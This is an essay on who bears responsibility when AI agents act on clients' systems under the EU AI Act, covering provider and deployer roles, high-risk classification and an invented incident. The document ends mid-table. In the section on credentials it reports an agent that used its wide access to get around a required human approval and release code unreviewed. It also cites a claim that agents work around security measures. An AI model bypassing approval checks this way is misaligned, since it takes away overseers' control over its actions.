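# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts on a client's systems: liability, accountability and human oversight under the EU AI Act

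## The parties, the agent and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to pursue a goal through actions such as running commands or changing settings. Some companies now let agents work on their customers' systems. For example, a security firm's agent might disconnect a customer's servers from the network, or a contractor's coding agent might edit a customer's database. If the action is a mistake, the customer suffers the damage, the security firm or contractor gave the agent its task, and another company usually built the agent.

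European law has no single rule for deciding which party is responsible for an AI agent's actions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. It places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. Contracts and the ordinary law of damages, not the Act, determine who compensates whom.

### What an agent is

No statute defines "AI agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that takes in input from its environment, processes it and then executes actions that may affect that environment. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, the kind that also runs chatbots, and usually counts as an "AI system" under the Act because it has some form of interface. Agents are therefore not a separate category, and the rules for AI systems and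 general-purpose models apply to them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then requests the use of one, such as a command that lists the programs running on a server. Ordinary code carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which makes its next request, and so on until the task ends. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, a guide by an Australian law firm, contrasts this with a "workflow", in which people fix the sequence of steps beforehand. Workflows are more predictable. They are also easier to judge afterwards because a person chose the step that did the damage, whereas the people behind an agent chose only its goal, tools and limits.

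*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) names autonomy, planning and tool use as the features of an agent that bear on liability. It is a discussion paper from a group of lawyers, academics and company representatives brought together by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to the paper, the range of tools usually determines how much harm an agent does when it malfunctions. For example, an agent that can only read a database can do little damage to it, even if the agent's plan is bad.

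### What changes with credentials on another company's systems

A credential is a password, key or token that a computer system uses to recognise an account and decide what it may do. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice for it to have any effect, but an agent with an administrator's credentials can act directly. The client's system checks only whether the account has permission to wipe a disk, so it will let an authorised agent wipe one even when that is a bad idea.

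Mallesons list deleted data, changed configurations, altered permissions and outages as possible results. They add that many agents try to work around obstacles, sometimes including security measures. IMDA's group heard of a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering was supposed to approve any change before it went live, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent's access was wide enough for it to get around the approval rule and release the fix without him.

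A company whose own agent wipes its own database is mostly responsible for the loss. When an agent acts on a client's systems, one firm sets the agent's limits and another bears the loss. The client gave the agent access for a purpose, and it is debatable whether that permission covers an action that defeats the purpose. Lander & Rogers' *Liability and agentic AI*, a note by another Australian law firm, identifies accountability as a particular problem where agents hold system-level permissions or delegated authority over accounts. Its examples of current use include security monitoring that responds to anomalies without human intervention.

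### The chain from model to customer

Four names cover the parties. The developer builds the agent or the model beneath it; where two companies do this, the one that builds the model is the model developer. The operator runs the agent and points it at a client's systems. The client is the organisation whose systems the agent acts on under a contract with the operator. A third party is anyone harmed by the agent who has no contract covering its use. (The AI Act has two labels of its own, provider and deployer, which do not line up neatly with these four.)

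In the usual chain, a model developer trains a general model and sells access to it. Another developer adds tools and instructions and sells the result as an agent product. A service firm buys the product and runs it for clients, who have customers of their own. The chain can be longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, counts seven steps, from collecting training data to monitoring the system in use. One company may perform several steps, and the companies may be in different countries.

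IMDA's group drew up a working list of who controls what. It includes a managed service that configures and runs agents on behalf of clients, which is almost exactly the operator. The relevant entries, shortened:

| Party | Controls | Does not control | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, guardrails in the model | How others use the model | Poor training data, weak filters |
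| Developer of the agent | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, features for human approval | How buyers use the agent and rely on it | Design flaws, weak security |
| Operator | Daily settings, approvals, pausing and rolling back, logs | Behaviour of the underlying model | Permissions too broad, no approval thresholds, poorly trained supervisors |
| Third party | Almost nothing | The whole chain | Supplying wrong information |

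The list has no separate entry for a client that has a service firm run the agent. That client still decides which accounts the operator can access and whether to keep backups of its data where the agent can't access them.

No party in the chain has full control. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital that uses a diagnostic system. The hospital can stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data never meets a patient but may have had a large influence on the diagnosis. An operator is in a similar position to the hospital.

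### An invented case

The following case is an invention, and so are all its figures.

In January 2027 a managed security firm (the operator) puts into service an agent, bought from a developer, to protect the systems of a hosting company (the client). In March 2027 the agent mistakes a backup job for an attack. The mistake is plausible because backup jobs and data thieves both copy many files in a short time. The agent isolates 40 servers (cuts them off from the network) and wipes a storage volume (a block of disk space that a server treats as one drive).

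The client loses 900,000 euros. A private customer of the client loses family photographs, which cost 1,500 euros to restore. This customer has a contract with the client but no contract that covers the use of the agent, so the customer is a third party.

The client pays the operator 240,000 euros a year, and the operator pays the developer 30,000. The client's loss of 900,000 euros thus equals almost four years of the operator's fee and thirty years of the developer's. The operator would understandably want the developer to cover that loss, but a developer that earns 30,000 euros a year from a product will not readily promise to do so. The Law Commission points out that proving why an AI system did what it did will most likely take expensive expert evidence. The private customer would not pay for that to recover 1,500 euros.

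### Precautions, explanations and payment

"Who is responsible?" can mean three things here, and the answers can differ.

Responsibility can mean the duty to take precautions. Regulation such as the AI Act sets this duty for companies in advance, whether or not anything later goes wrong. A company can therefore be fined for a breach even if nobody can show a loss. According to an article on agents in Solicitors Journal, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In the invented case, regulation determines what the developer and the operator had to do before March to prevent the mistake or to stop it halfway. The Act may have required less than one would expect, because its duties for high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest rules, start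 on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

Responsibility can also mean accountability, the duty to explain and justify what happened, whether or not anyone owes money. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, quoted in Solicitors Journal, tells the boards and senior managers of banks that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". After the March incident, the client will want the operator to explain within hours why a storage volume is gone, and the client's customers will want the same explanation from the client. Settling who owes money may take lawyers years. An agent can print out reasons for its steps, but IMDA's paper warns that this text is itself generated language and need not match how the model arrived at the action. An operator therefore cannot explain much with the agent's stated reasons alone.

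Responsibility can also mean liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Solicitors Journal distinguishes liability from accountability, noting that what a regulator expects of a board may inform a court's view of who is liable but need not decide it. In an example from the Law Commission, a household robot that was thoroughly tested to every applicable standard injures an infant, and nobody can find out why. If the companies behind it took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty of care and owe nothing in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for carelessness. They would still have to account for their actions. A company can also owe money without having been careless, because it promised in a contract to cover the loss or because a statute imposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault.

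### Why the agent cannot be the one who answers

An agent cannot be the answer to any of these questions, because it has no legal personality. The law confers this status, which carries rights and obligations that commonly include owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. People and companies have it, and the Law Commission mentions that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. AI systems do not have it, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, and a claimant has to find a person or company behind it.

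The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, starts from the same premise in its statement on AI harms, which Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) dates to 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, the statement reasons that AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around them. The statement binds no court and concerns only England and Wales, but the AI Act also places its duties on people and organisations, never on the software.

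In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal within the limits of an authority. A principal is generally not liable when a human agent exceeds those limits, and an employer is generally not liable for what an employee does on business of their own. Mallesons think an operator is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that its AI agent likewise exceeded its instructions. They write that AI agents are IT systems, neither employees nor agents in the legal sense, and that the safest course is to assume liability for whatever one's agent does. A Canadian tribunal has already rejected an airline's attempt to deny responsibility for its chatbot. Lander & Rogers are less sure, and think it depends on the facts whether an AI agent's acts count as those of a principal. No Australian ruling seems to settle the question. For planning purposes, Mallesons'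 assumption is the better one, because an operator that relies on it will only have been too careful if it proves wrong.

One proposal is to make AI agents legal persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of a new legal status for robots, but a group of experts called it inappropriate in an open letter, and nothing came of it. The Law Commission sets out arguments on both sides. Legal personality could fill gaps where no human or company is liable, and it might give AI systems a reason to avoid causing harm. But developers could use it to shield themselves from claims, and someone would have to work out how software can hold money. Money seems to be the main obstacle, because an agent that owns nothing cannot pay 900,000 euros. The developer, the operator or an insurer would have to fund it, and the client might as well claim from them directly.

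None of this guarantees that anyone will pay for the harm. A court may treat the wiping of the volume as the operator's act and still find that the operator was not at fault. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for harms for which no person or company is liable. IMDA's group left open who should bear the loss when every company took proper safeguards and the agent caused harm anyway. If nobody is held liable in the invented case, the client and the owner of the photographs bear their own losses.

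### The order of the tasks

Much of this can be settled before the agent goes into service in January 2027, most easily in a fixed order.

1. Roles. The AI Act ties its duties to the part a company plays, so nobody can look up a duty before knowing who plays which part.
2. Risk class. The strictest duties apply only if the agent counts as a high-risk AI system.
3. Oversight. Named people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the agent. How much of this the Act itself demands depends on the risk class.
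4. Approvals. Someone has to list the high-consequence actions, those that are hard to reverse or can cause large loss, and decide which of them must wait for a person's consent. Wiping a storage volume is an obvious candidate.
5. Contract. Once it is clear who watches and who approves, the developer, the operator and the client can agree who bears which loss and up to what amount.
6. Evidence. The parties need records that show what the agent did and who approved it, and they need to start keeping them before the first incident.
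7. Compensation. Who finally pays depends on the contract where there is one, on the general law where there is none, and in both cases on what the records can prove.

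## Finding out who is provider and who is deployer

The AI Act sorts most companies in the chain into providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for private purposes. Both definitions are in Article 3, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets them out in a table. (The Act also has the word "operator", but there it is a collective name for providers, deployers and others, not just for the firm that runs an agent.)

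One company can be both provider and deployer, as when a security firm builds an agent in-house and runs it under its own name. The Act also applies to providers outside Europe if anyone uses their system's output in the EU, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's *Article 3* page includes decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments" among an AI system's possible outputs, so a command that an American agent sends to a server in Frankfurt probably counts.

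### The model and the agent around it

The European Commission takes the view that the rules for AI systems and those for general-purpose models both apply to agents. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that an agent built on another company's model consists of two regulated objects, which can have different providers. The model developer is responsible for the model, and the company that added the tools and instructions and sells the result is responsible for the agent.

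The duties of general-purpose model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, long before those for high-risk systems. According to the Arab 48 news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), all these developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do. This last duty matters most for agents, because an agent's developer rarely knows the model's weaknesses first-hand.

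Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm on a wide scale, have further duties. They must test the models, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Freshfields note that the duties to assess risks and protect the model last for its whole lifecycle, including when others use it. A model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive in whether the European Commission designates it as having systemic risk. If it does, the developer has to consider how agents will use the model. These duties still apply if the model has an open licence, which can exempt a developer from some documentation only when the model does not have systemic risk.

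Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's Commitment 8, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to decide who within the company oversees the risks, owns them, supports and monitors their management, and provides assurance.

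CERRE (2025), the Centre on Regulation in Europe, points out that developers of less powerful models, those without systemic risk, have no comparable duties once the model is on the market and do not have to exchange information about serious incidents with downstream companies. If such a model has already led one agent to mistake a backup for an attack, the rules do not require its developer to warn the next company that builds on it.

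A company that retrains a model can become a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* traces this rule to Commission guidance of July 2025, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as a third of the computation used to train the original model. Few service firms will come near that, and writing instructions for a model or connecting it to tools involves no training.

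### How an operator or client becomes a provider

An operator or client that starts out as a deployer can acquire the provider's duties for the whole agent. Article 25(1) describes three ways this can happen, all of which require the agent to be a high-risk AI system already or to become one. Whether it is high-risk has to be determined separately. The European Commission's *Article 25* page has the current text, including the changes made in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act.

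The simplest way to become a provider is to put one's name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. An operator that buys a high-risk agent and sells it to clients as its own product becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the code. In this case the Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, but it makes no such allowance for companies that modify a system or change its purpose.

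A company also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system and the system stays high-risk. Article 3(23), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, defines this as a change made after the system came onto the market and "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check of the system against the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

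CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this to a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the system to evaluate its own staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos, that is likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or changes the scoring weights through a menu that the vendor supplied. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, are among the CERRE members that supported the series or gave input.

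Much therefore depends on what the provider documented in its initial assessment. If the developer of a high-risk agent assessed it with a setting that lets it wipe disks, an operator that turns the setting on has probably not made an unforeseen change. If the developer assessed an agent that can only read logs and isolate servers, an operator that connects a disk-wiping tool will find it much harder to argue that the change was foreseen. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the assessment, and that this choice determines who has to repeat it later.

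The last way to become a provider is to change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, even without any technical change. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, similarly includes building an agent to sift CVs. A service firm might become a provider almost by accident if it runs a general IT agent for a client and agrees to let the client use it to rank job applicants too.

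It is harder to tell who the provider is when nobody chose to change the system's purpose. CERRE describes a general agent with access to a whole organisation's systems that starts doing things that count towards a high-risk purpose without being told to. It finds Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to this situation, because the provision is written for cases where a company has changed the purpose. Based on that wording, I expect the developer to remain the provider unless the operator noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue.

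### What the old provider and the suppliers owe

Once another company has become the provider, the original one is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, the European Commission's text of Article 25(2) states that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

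This exception gives developers a good reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding them in the terms alone would not be enough. Under the draft, if a developer presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk from the start. The developer is then its provider, and an operator that uses it for a high-risk purpose is an ordinary deployer. If the developer clearly excludes those uses in all its materials, an operator that still uses the agent for them becomes the provider and has no right to the developer's help. Operators therefore need to check the developer's marketing materials as well as the contract to know which role they have.

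Under Article 25(4), whoever supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and other assistance it will give so that the provider can meet its own obligations. For an agent, the suppliers might include the model developer and the company behind a tool that runs commands on servers. Firms that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. An operator that is only a deployer has no claim under Article 25(4), so it has to negotiate for the same information.

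### Who uses the agent "under its authority"

When a service firm runs an agent on a client's network, both companies could be deployers. The firm operates the software, while the client owns the servers and issued the credentials.

The Act does not define "authority". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe it as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for "the manner of the actual use". A company can have authority without technical control, as long as it decides what the system is used for and how. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission wrote them for Article 50, the part of the Act on chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content. But the Act has only one definition of deployer, so it would be odd to read the word differently for an agent that changes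 servers.

In one of the Commission's examples, a company remains the deployer if it brings in contractors to operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. In another, a company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The client of a security firm could resemble either company.

Suppose first that the client pays for protection, and the operator chooses the agent, sets its limits and monitors it. The operator is then the deployer, and the client is like the company that commissioned the advertisement. The client knows about the agent and gave it access, but consenting to access is different from deciding how that access is used. A client that hires a security firm for its judgement doesn't usually control how the firm works.

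Suppose the agent can isolate a server by itself, but one of the client's employees must click to approve before it wipes anything. On a narrow reading, the operator is still the only deployer, because the client can only refuse single actions and has no influence on the agent's purpose or settings. On a wider reading, the click is a decision about how the agent is actually used, so the client is a deployer as well. The definition does not limit a system to one deployer, but it does not explain how two independent firms would share the role. I think the narrow reading is right when the client can only veto actions. A client that also writes the list of permitted actions, or can order the operator to switch the agent on, should expect to count as a deployer. *Label Me This* (2026), a note by the American law firm Jones Walker, similarly treats a brand as a likely deployer if it selects the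 tools, sets parameters or directs the use of AI in its advertising.

If the client licenses an agent and runs it with its own staff, the client is the deployer and the developer is the provider. These roles stay the same if the client hires a service firm to look after the agent on the client's instructions, because the firm is then a contractor in the Commission's sense. The employees who give the agent its tasks are not separate deployers. It is less clear who the deployer is when the service firm gradually takes over the decisions, as often happens when the client has no security specialists of its own. Authority depends on who actually makes the decisions, even if the client is still in charge under the contract.

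Jones Walker recommends that agency and vendor agreements record who decides whether to use AI. For an agent that acts on a client's systems, it would also be useful to record who chooses its tools, who sets its limits and who can stop it.

### Several builders and drifting behaviour

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that the separation of provider and deployer "collapses" when several parts make up one agent. In its example, a deployer takes a model that anyone can download, adds software that runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer has fundamentally changed what the system can do, and the paper finds no clear framework in the Act for attributing liability for the results.

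The example is less troublesome than they suggest. The company in it has developed an AI system and, if it runs the agent under its own name, is that system's provider as well as its deployer. The company that published the model is the provider of the model. This is the distinction between two regulated objects that Nannini and colleagues make, and it gives each company something to answer for. (It does not settle who compensates the owner of the database, but the Act was never going to settle that.)

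Long chains of AI systems give the critics a better argument. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which adjust anaesthetic doses and alarm thresholds. A planned update improves the first system and probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the other two were never tested with the new kind of score, so one of them may perform worse even though nobody changed it. The combination can therefore become more dangerous even if every provider has fulfilled its duties. The same problem arises when an agent relies on other agents.

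One response is to distinguish more roles. The journal article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* proposes four: the provider of the model, the company that fine-tunes it, the integrator that builds it into a product, and the deployer. These roles describe the chain better, but a firm with two of them would still have to work out which duties come with each.

A separate difficulty is behavioural drift, where an agent's behaviour changes over time although nobody has rewritten it, for example because it stores notes from earlier tasks and relies on them later. Article 25(1)(b) covers companies that make a substantial modification, and arguably no company makes one when an agent drifts. The operator would then still be a deployer, and the developer would still be the provider. This argument is weaker if the operator chose what the agent remembers or gave it new tools, because the operator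 may then have caused the change.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, the duty falls on the developer, who may not sell such an agent for high-risk use.

Nannini and colleagues also defend the Act's lack of a category for agents as a deliberate choice, because a definition based on function need not change whenever engineers find a new way to build a system. They advise providers to spend less effort classifying the architecture and to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Arab 48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, has likewise defended the Act as able to keep up, since its rules cover the whole lifecycle of models.

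Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, take a position between the two camps. Their article came out of a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. They accept that the Act's roles "do not map cleanly" onto the way agents work, but they want to make the existing duties work along the whole chain rather than start again. They also list open questions, including who watches for drift after an agent goes into use and who may suspend its approval. This seems the most sensible view to me. The two roles are workable when a developer, an operator and a client have one agent between them, but they work much less well for purposes that an agent takes on by itself and for failures that arise between several systems.

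The Commission has promised guidance on part of this. According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), it announced in December 2025 that guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain would follow in 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification separately. In a footnote to its May 2026 draft on classification, the Commission again promised guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when each part of Article 25(1) applies. Neither set seems to have been published by early December 2026, even as a draft.

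### The roles in the invented case

In the invented case, the operator buys a finished agent and runs it for the hosting company. If the operator keeps the developer's name on the agent and decides how it is used, the roles are as follows.

| Party | Role under the Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, if separate | Provider of the model | Another company retrains the model on a large scale |
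| Developer | Provider of the agent | Another company takes over a high-risk agent in one of the ways in Article 25(1) |
| Operator | Deployer | It becomes a provider too if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk agent, or gives an ordinary one a high-risk purpose |
| Client | None | It becomes a deployer if it decides whether and how to use the agent |
| Owner of the photographs | None | Nothing in the case |

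Providers and deployers have few duties in early 2027. Article 25(1) transfers the obligations for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. According to the European Commission, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI does not cover systems that work only in the background. An agent that only exchanges commands with servers is such a system. Only a model developer would already have substantial duties under the Act.

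It would be a mistake for the client to avoid all decisions about the agent because the table suggests they could make it a deployer. A deployer of a high-risk system has to arrange human oversight, which costs money, but a client with no say over the agent has no way to stop it from wiping the volume.

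## Checking whether the agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. If an agent falls outside that category, the Act does not require its developer to include a way to stop it, or its operator to have anyone monitor it.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, and less on how much damage it can do. An agent that only sorts job applications is high-risk, even though one that can wipe a company's disks may not be.

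### The two routes in Article 6

Under Article 6(1), an agent can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also be one that requires a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent body. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts, toys, cars and aircraft.

Article 6(2) applies to an agent whose intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* names the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

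The product route will rarely matter for an agent that works on ordinary servers and databases, but it can matter when the agent's work extends to a regulated product. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover AI that a company supplies as an add-on or a remote service, so a service firm's agent that adjusts hospital equipment over the internet could be a safety component of that equipment.

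The Digital Omnibus changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a component counts if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation, with no bearing on safety, does not count. Under a new Article 6(1b), however, such a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety.

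The European Commission illustrates the failure test with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though its only purpose is to save energy. A system that plans heating times around the family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a high bill. The Commission counts false positives as malfunctions, which would include mistaking a backup job for an attack. But it does not count purely financial loss as danger, and most of the client's 900,000 euro loss in the invented case would be purely financial.

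Agents that run industrial machines are a special case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, and they should apply by 2 August 2028.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

An agent with a purpose listed in Annex III can still escape the category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) describes four kinds of work that can qualify:

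- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- preparing for an assessment

These exemptions don't apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. An agent that converts CVs to a common format might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but an agent that ranks the applicants will not be, because it profiles them.

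A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into service, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Few agents that change things on a client's systems will fit the exceptions, which mostly describe work that leaves the decision to someone else.

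### What the draft guidelines add

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its deadline. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor's blog, advises companies that depart from the guidelines to keep a written record of their reasons.

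No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The draft predates the new definition of "safety component", so the Commission will have to revise parts of it.

Under the draft, a system's purpose decides whether it is high-risk. The provider has to assess this before the system goes on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Evidence of the purpose includes advertising as well as technical documents, so a developer that describes its agent as a network tool in the manual and a recruitment tool in its brochures has given it both purposes.

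Having a person approve an agent's actions does not change whether the agent is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), an article on a legal commentary website, explains the Commission's reasoning that human approval of each step changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it works. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so that oversight cannot also exempt them from the category. For example, a CV-sifting agent is still high-risk if the operator's staff confirm every action it takes.

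A developer also cannot avoid the high-risk category by dividing the work between several agents. For example, one agent might extract qualifications from CVs, another score them and a third send out rejections. According to Mondaq, the draft treats such a combination as a single AI system if the agents together serve a high-risk purpose or their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The rule expressly covers agents that coordinate linked actions.

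The draft is strictest about agents sold for every use, which count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The European Commission applies this in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This is debatable, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends and specifies, and calls uses outside that purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if they can be foreseen. A developer that never mentioned recruitment could argue that using its agent to rank applicants is misuse. The Commission would presumably answer that a company that advertises an agent for every use has specified recruitment too.

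### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the area of Annex III closest to what security agents do. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, takes three conditions from the draft. An agent is high-risk in this area only if it meets all of them:

1. Its intended use is as a safety component.
2. That use is part of running critical digital infrastructure, controlling road traffic, or supplying people with water, gas, heat or power.
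3. Its deployer is a "critical entity", an organisation designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

Under the last condition, the same agent can be high-risk at one company but not at another. A developer may not know which kind of company it is selling to, because a critical entity does not have to tell suppliers about its designation. The entity can instead ask for a product that meets the high-risk rules when it invites bids.

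This condition causes a problem when a service firm runs the agent, because the firm is usually the deployer but the designated critical entity will normally be its client. Read literally, the condition would make an agent that controls the pressure in a city's water network high-risk if the water company ran it, but not if an undesignated contractor did. The Commission is unlikely to want this, since the danger to the public is the same. Until the final guidelines settle the point, a service firm should assume that its client's designation counts.

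"Safety component" also has a narrow meaning here. According to McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or property damage. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include a pressure sensor in a water network and AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, lists a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre and says that none of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply to it.

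Systems that only support or optimise operations are not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's examples include software that predicts network load and software that forecasts electricity demand while separate systems keep the grid safe. In some examples, the classification depends on whether the AI can act. A traffic system that provides insights but doesn't trigger any changes is not high-risk, and neither are patrol robots in a heating plant that can detect a problem but cannot intervene.

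### Why most security agents fall outside

The draft excludes AI systems used solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category. This exclusion comes from *Recital 55*, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains why critical infrastructure is on the list. McCann FitzGerald give AI that monitors the cybersecurity of energy grids as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

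Many security agents that can shut systems down therefore need no human oversight under the Act. If the provider intends an agent only for cybersecurity, the Act doesn't require anyone to supervise it, even if it can disconnect every server in a critical data centre. The Act would, however, require human oversight of an AI system that controls the fire alarms in the same building.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. The high-risk category exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and most mistakes by security agents lose money and data without injuring anyone. If every security tool at a power company were high-risk, its developer would have to assess and document it before the company could use it, and attacks would continue in the meantime. Cybersecurity law also applies to many of these companies, whatever the AI Act requires. A rule based on purpose is also easy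 to apply, because a developer knows that it sells security software but often can't know what a client's servers control.

The argument against the exclusion is that an agent's purpose does not limit the harm it can do. A security agent that isolates the wrong server at a water company could stop the same pumps as a faulty control agent. The draft's other examples are also hard to reconcile with the exclusion. The patrol robots are outside the category because they cannot intervene, which suggests that robots that can intervene might be inside it. McCann FitzGerald's cybersecurity example concerns monitoring, and an agent that isolates servers does much more than monitor.

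The exclusion does not apply to the product route either, because Recital 55 concerns only critical infrastructure, as the European Commission points out in a footnote. A cybersecurity component of a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. A security agent built into a connected medical device could therefore be high-risk, while a similar agent on a power grid would not be.

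There is also a legal argument against the exclusion, because a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Under Article 6(1b), which is newer than the draft, AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", with no exception for cybersecurity. A court could apply this to a security agent able to cut off a hospital's electricity. But Article 6(1b) begins as an exception to the rule about convenience and efficiency, so a court might apply it only in that context. Lawmakers also could have removed the exclusion in July 2026 but did not.

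The exclusion seems reasonable for agents that can only affect data and office systems. It is hard to defend for agents that can stop a pump or disconnect a power line, because their mistakes can injure people, whatever the agents were built for. A better test would be whether the agent can interrupt a physical service.

Even under the present draft, relying on the exclusion is risky because it covers only systems used *solely* for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's list of high-risk systems includes AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution or stability. An agent that searches the same data for both intruders and technical faults has a safety purpose as well as a security one. A pure security agent may also lose the exclusion if its alerts make a control agent shut down part of the grid, because linked agents are assessed together under the draft.

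### Five agents classified

The table applies the draft to five agents, assuming that their developers describe them accurately.

| Agent | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The invented case's security agent | No. Its only purpose is cybersecurity. | Its developer also sells it to control fire alarms or cooling, or to evaluate staff |
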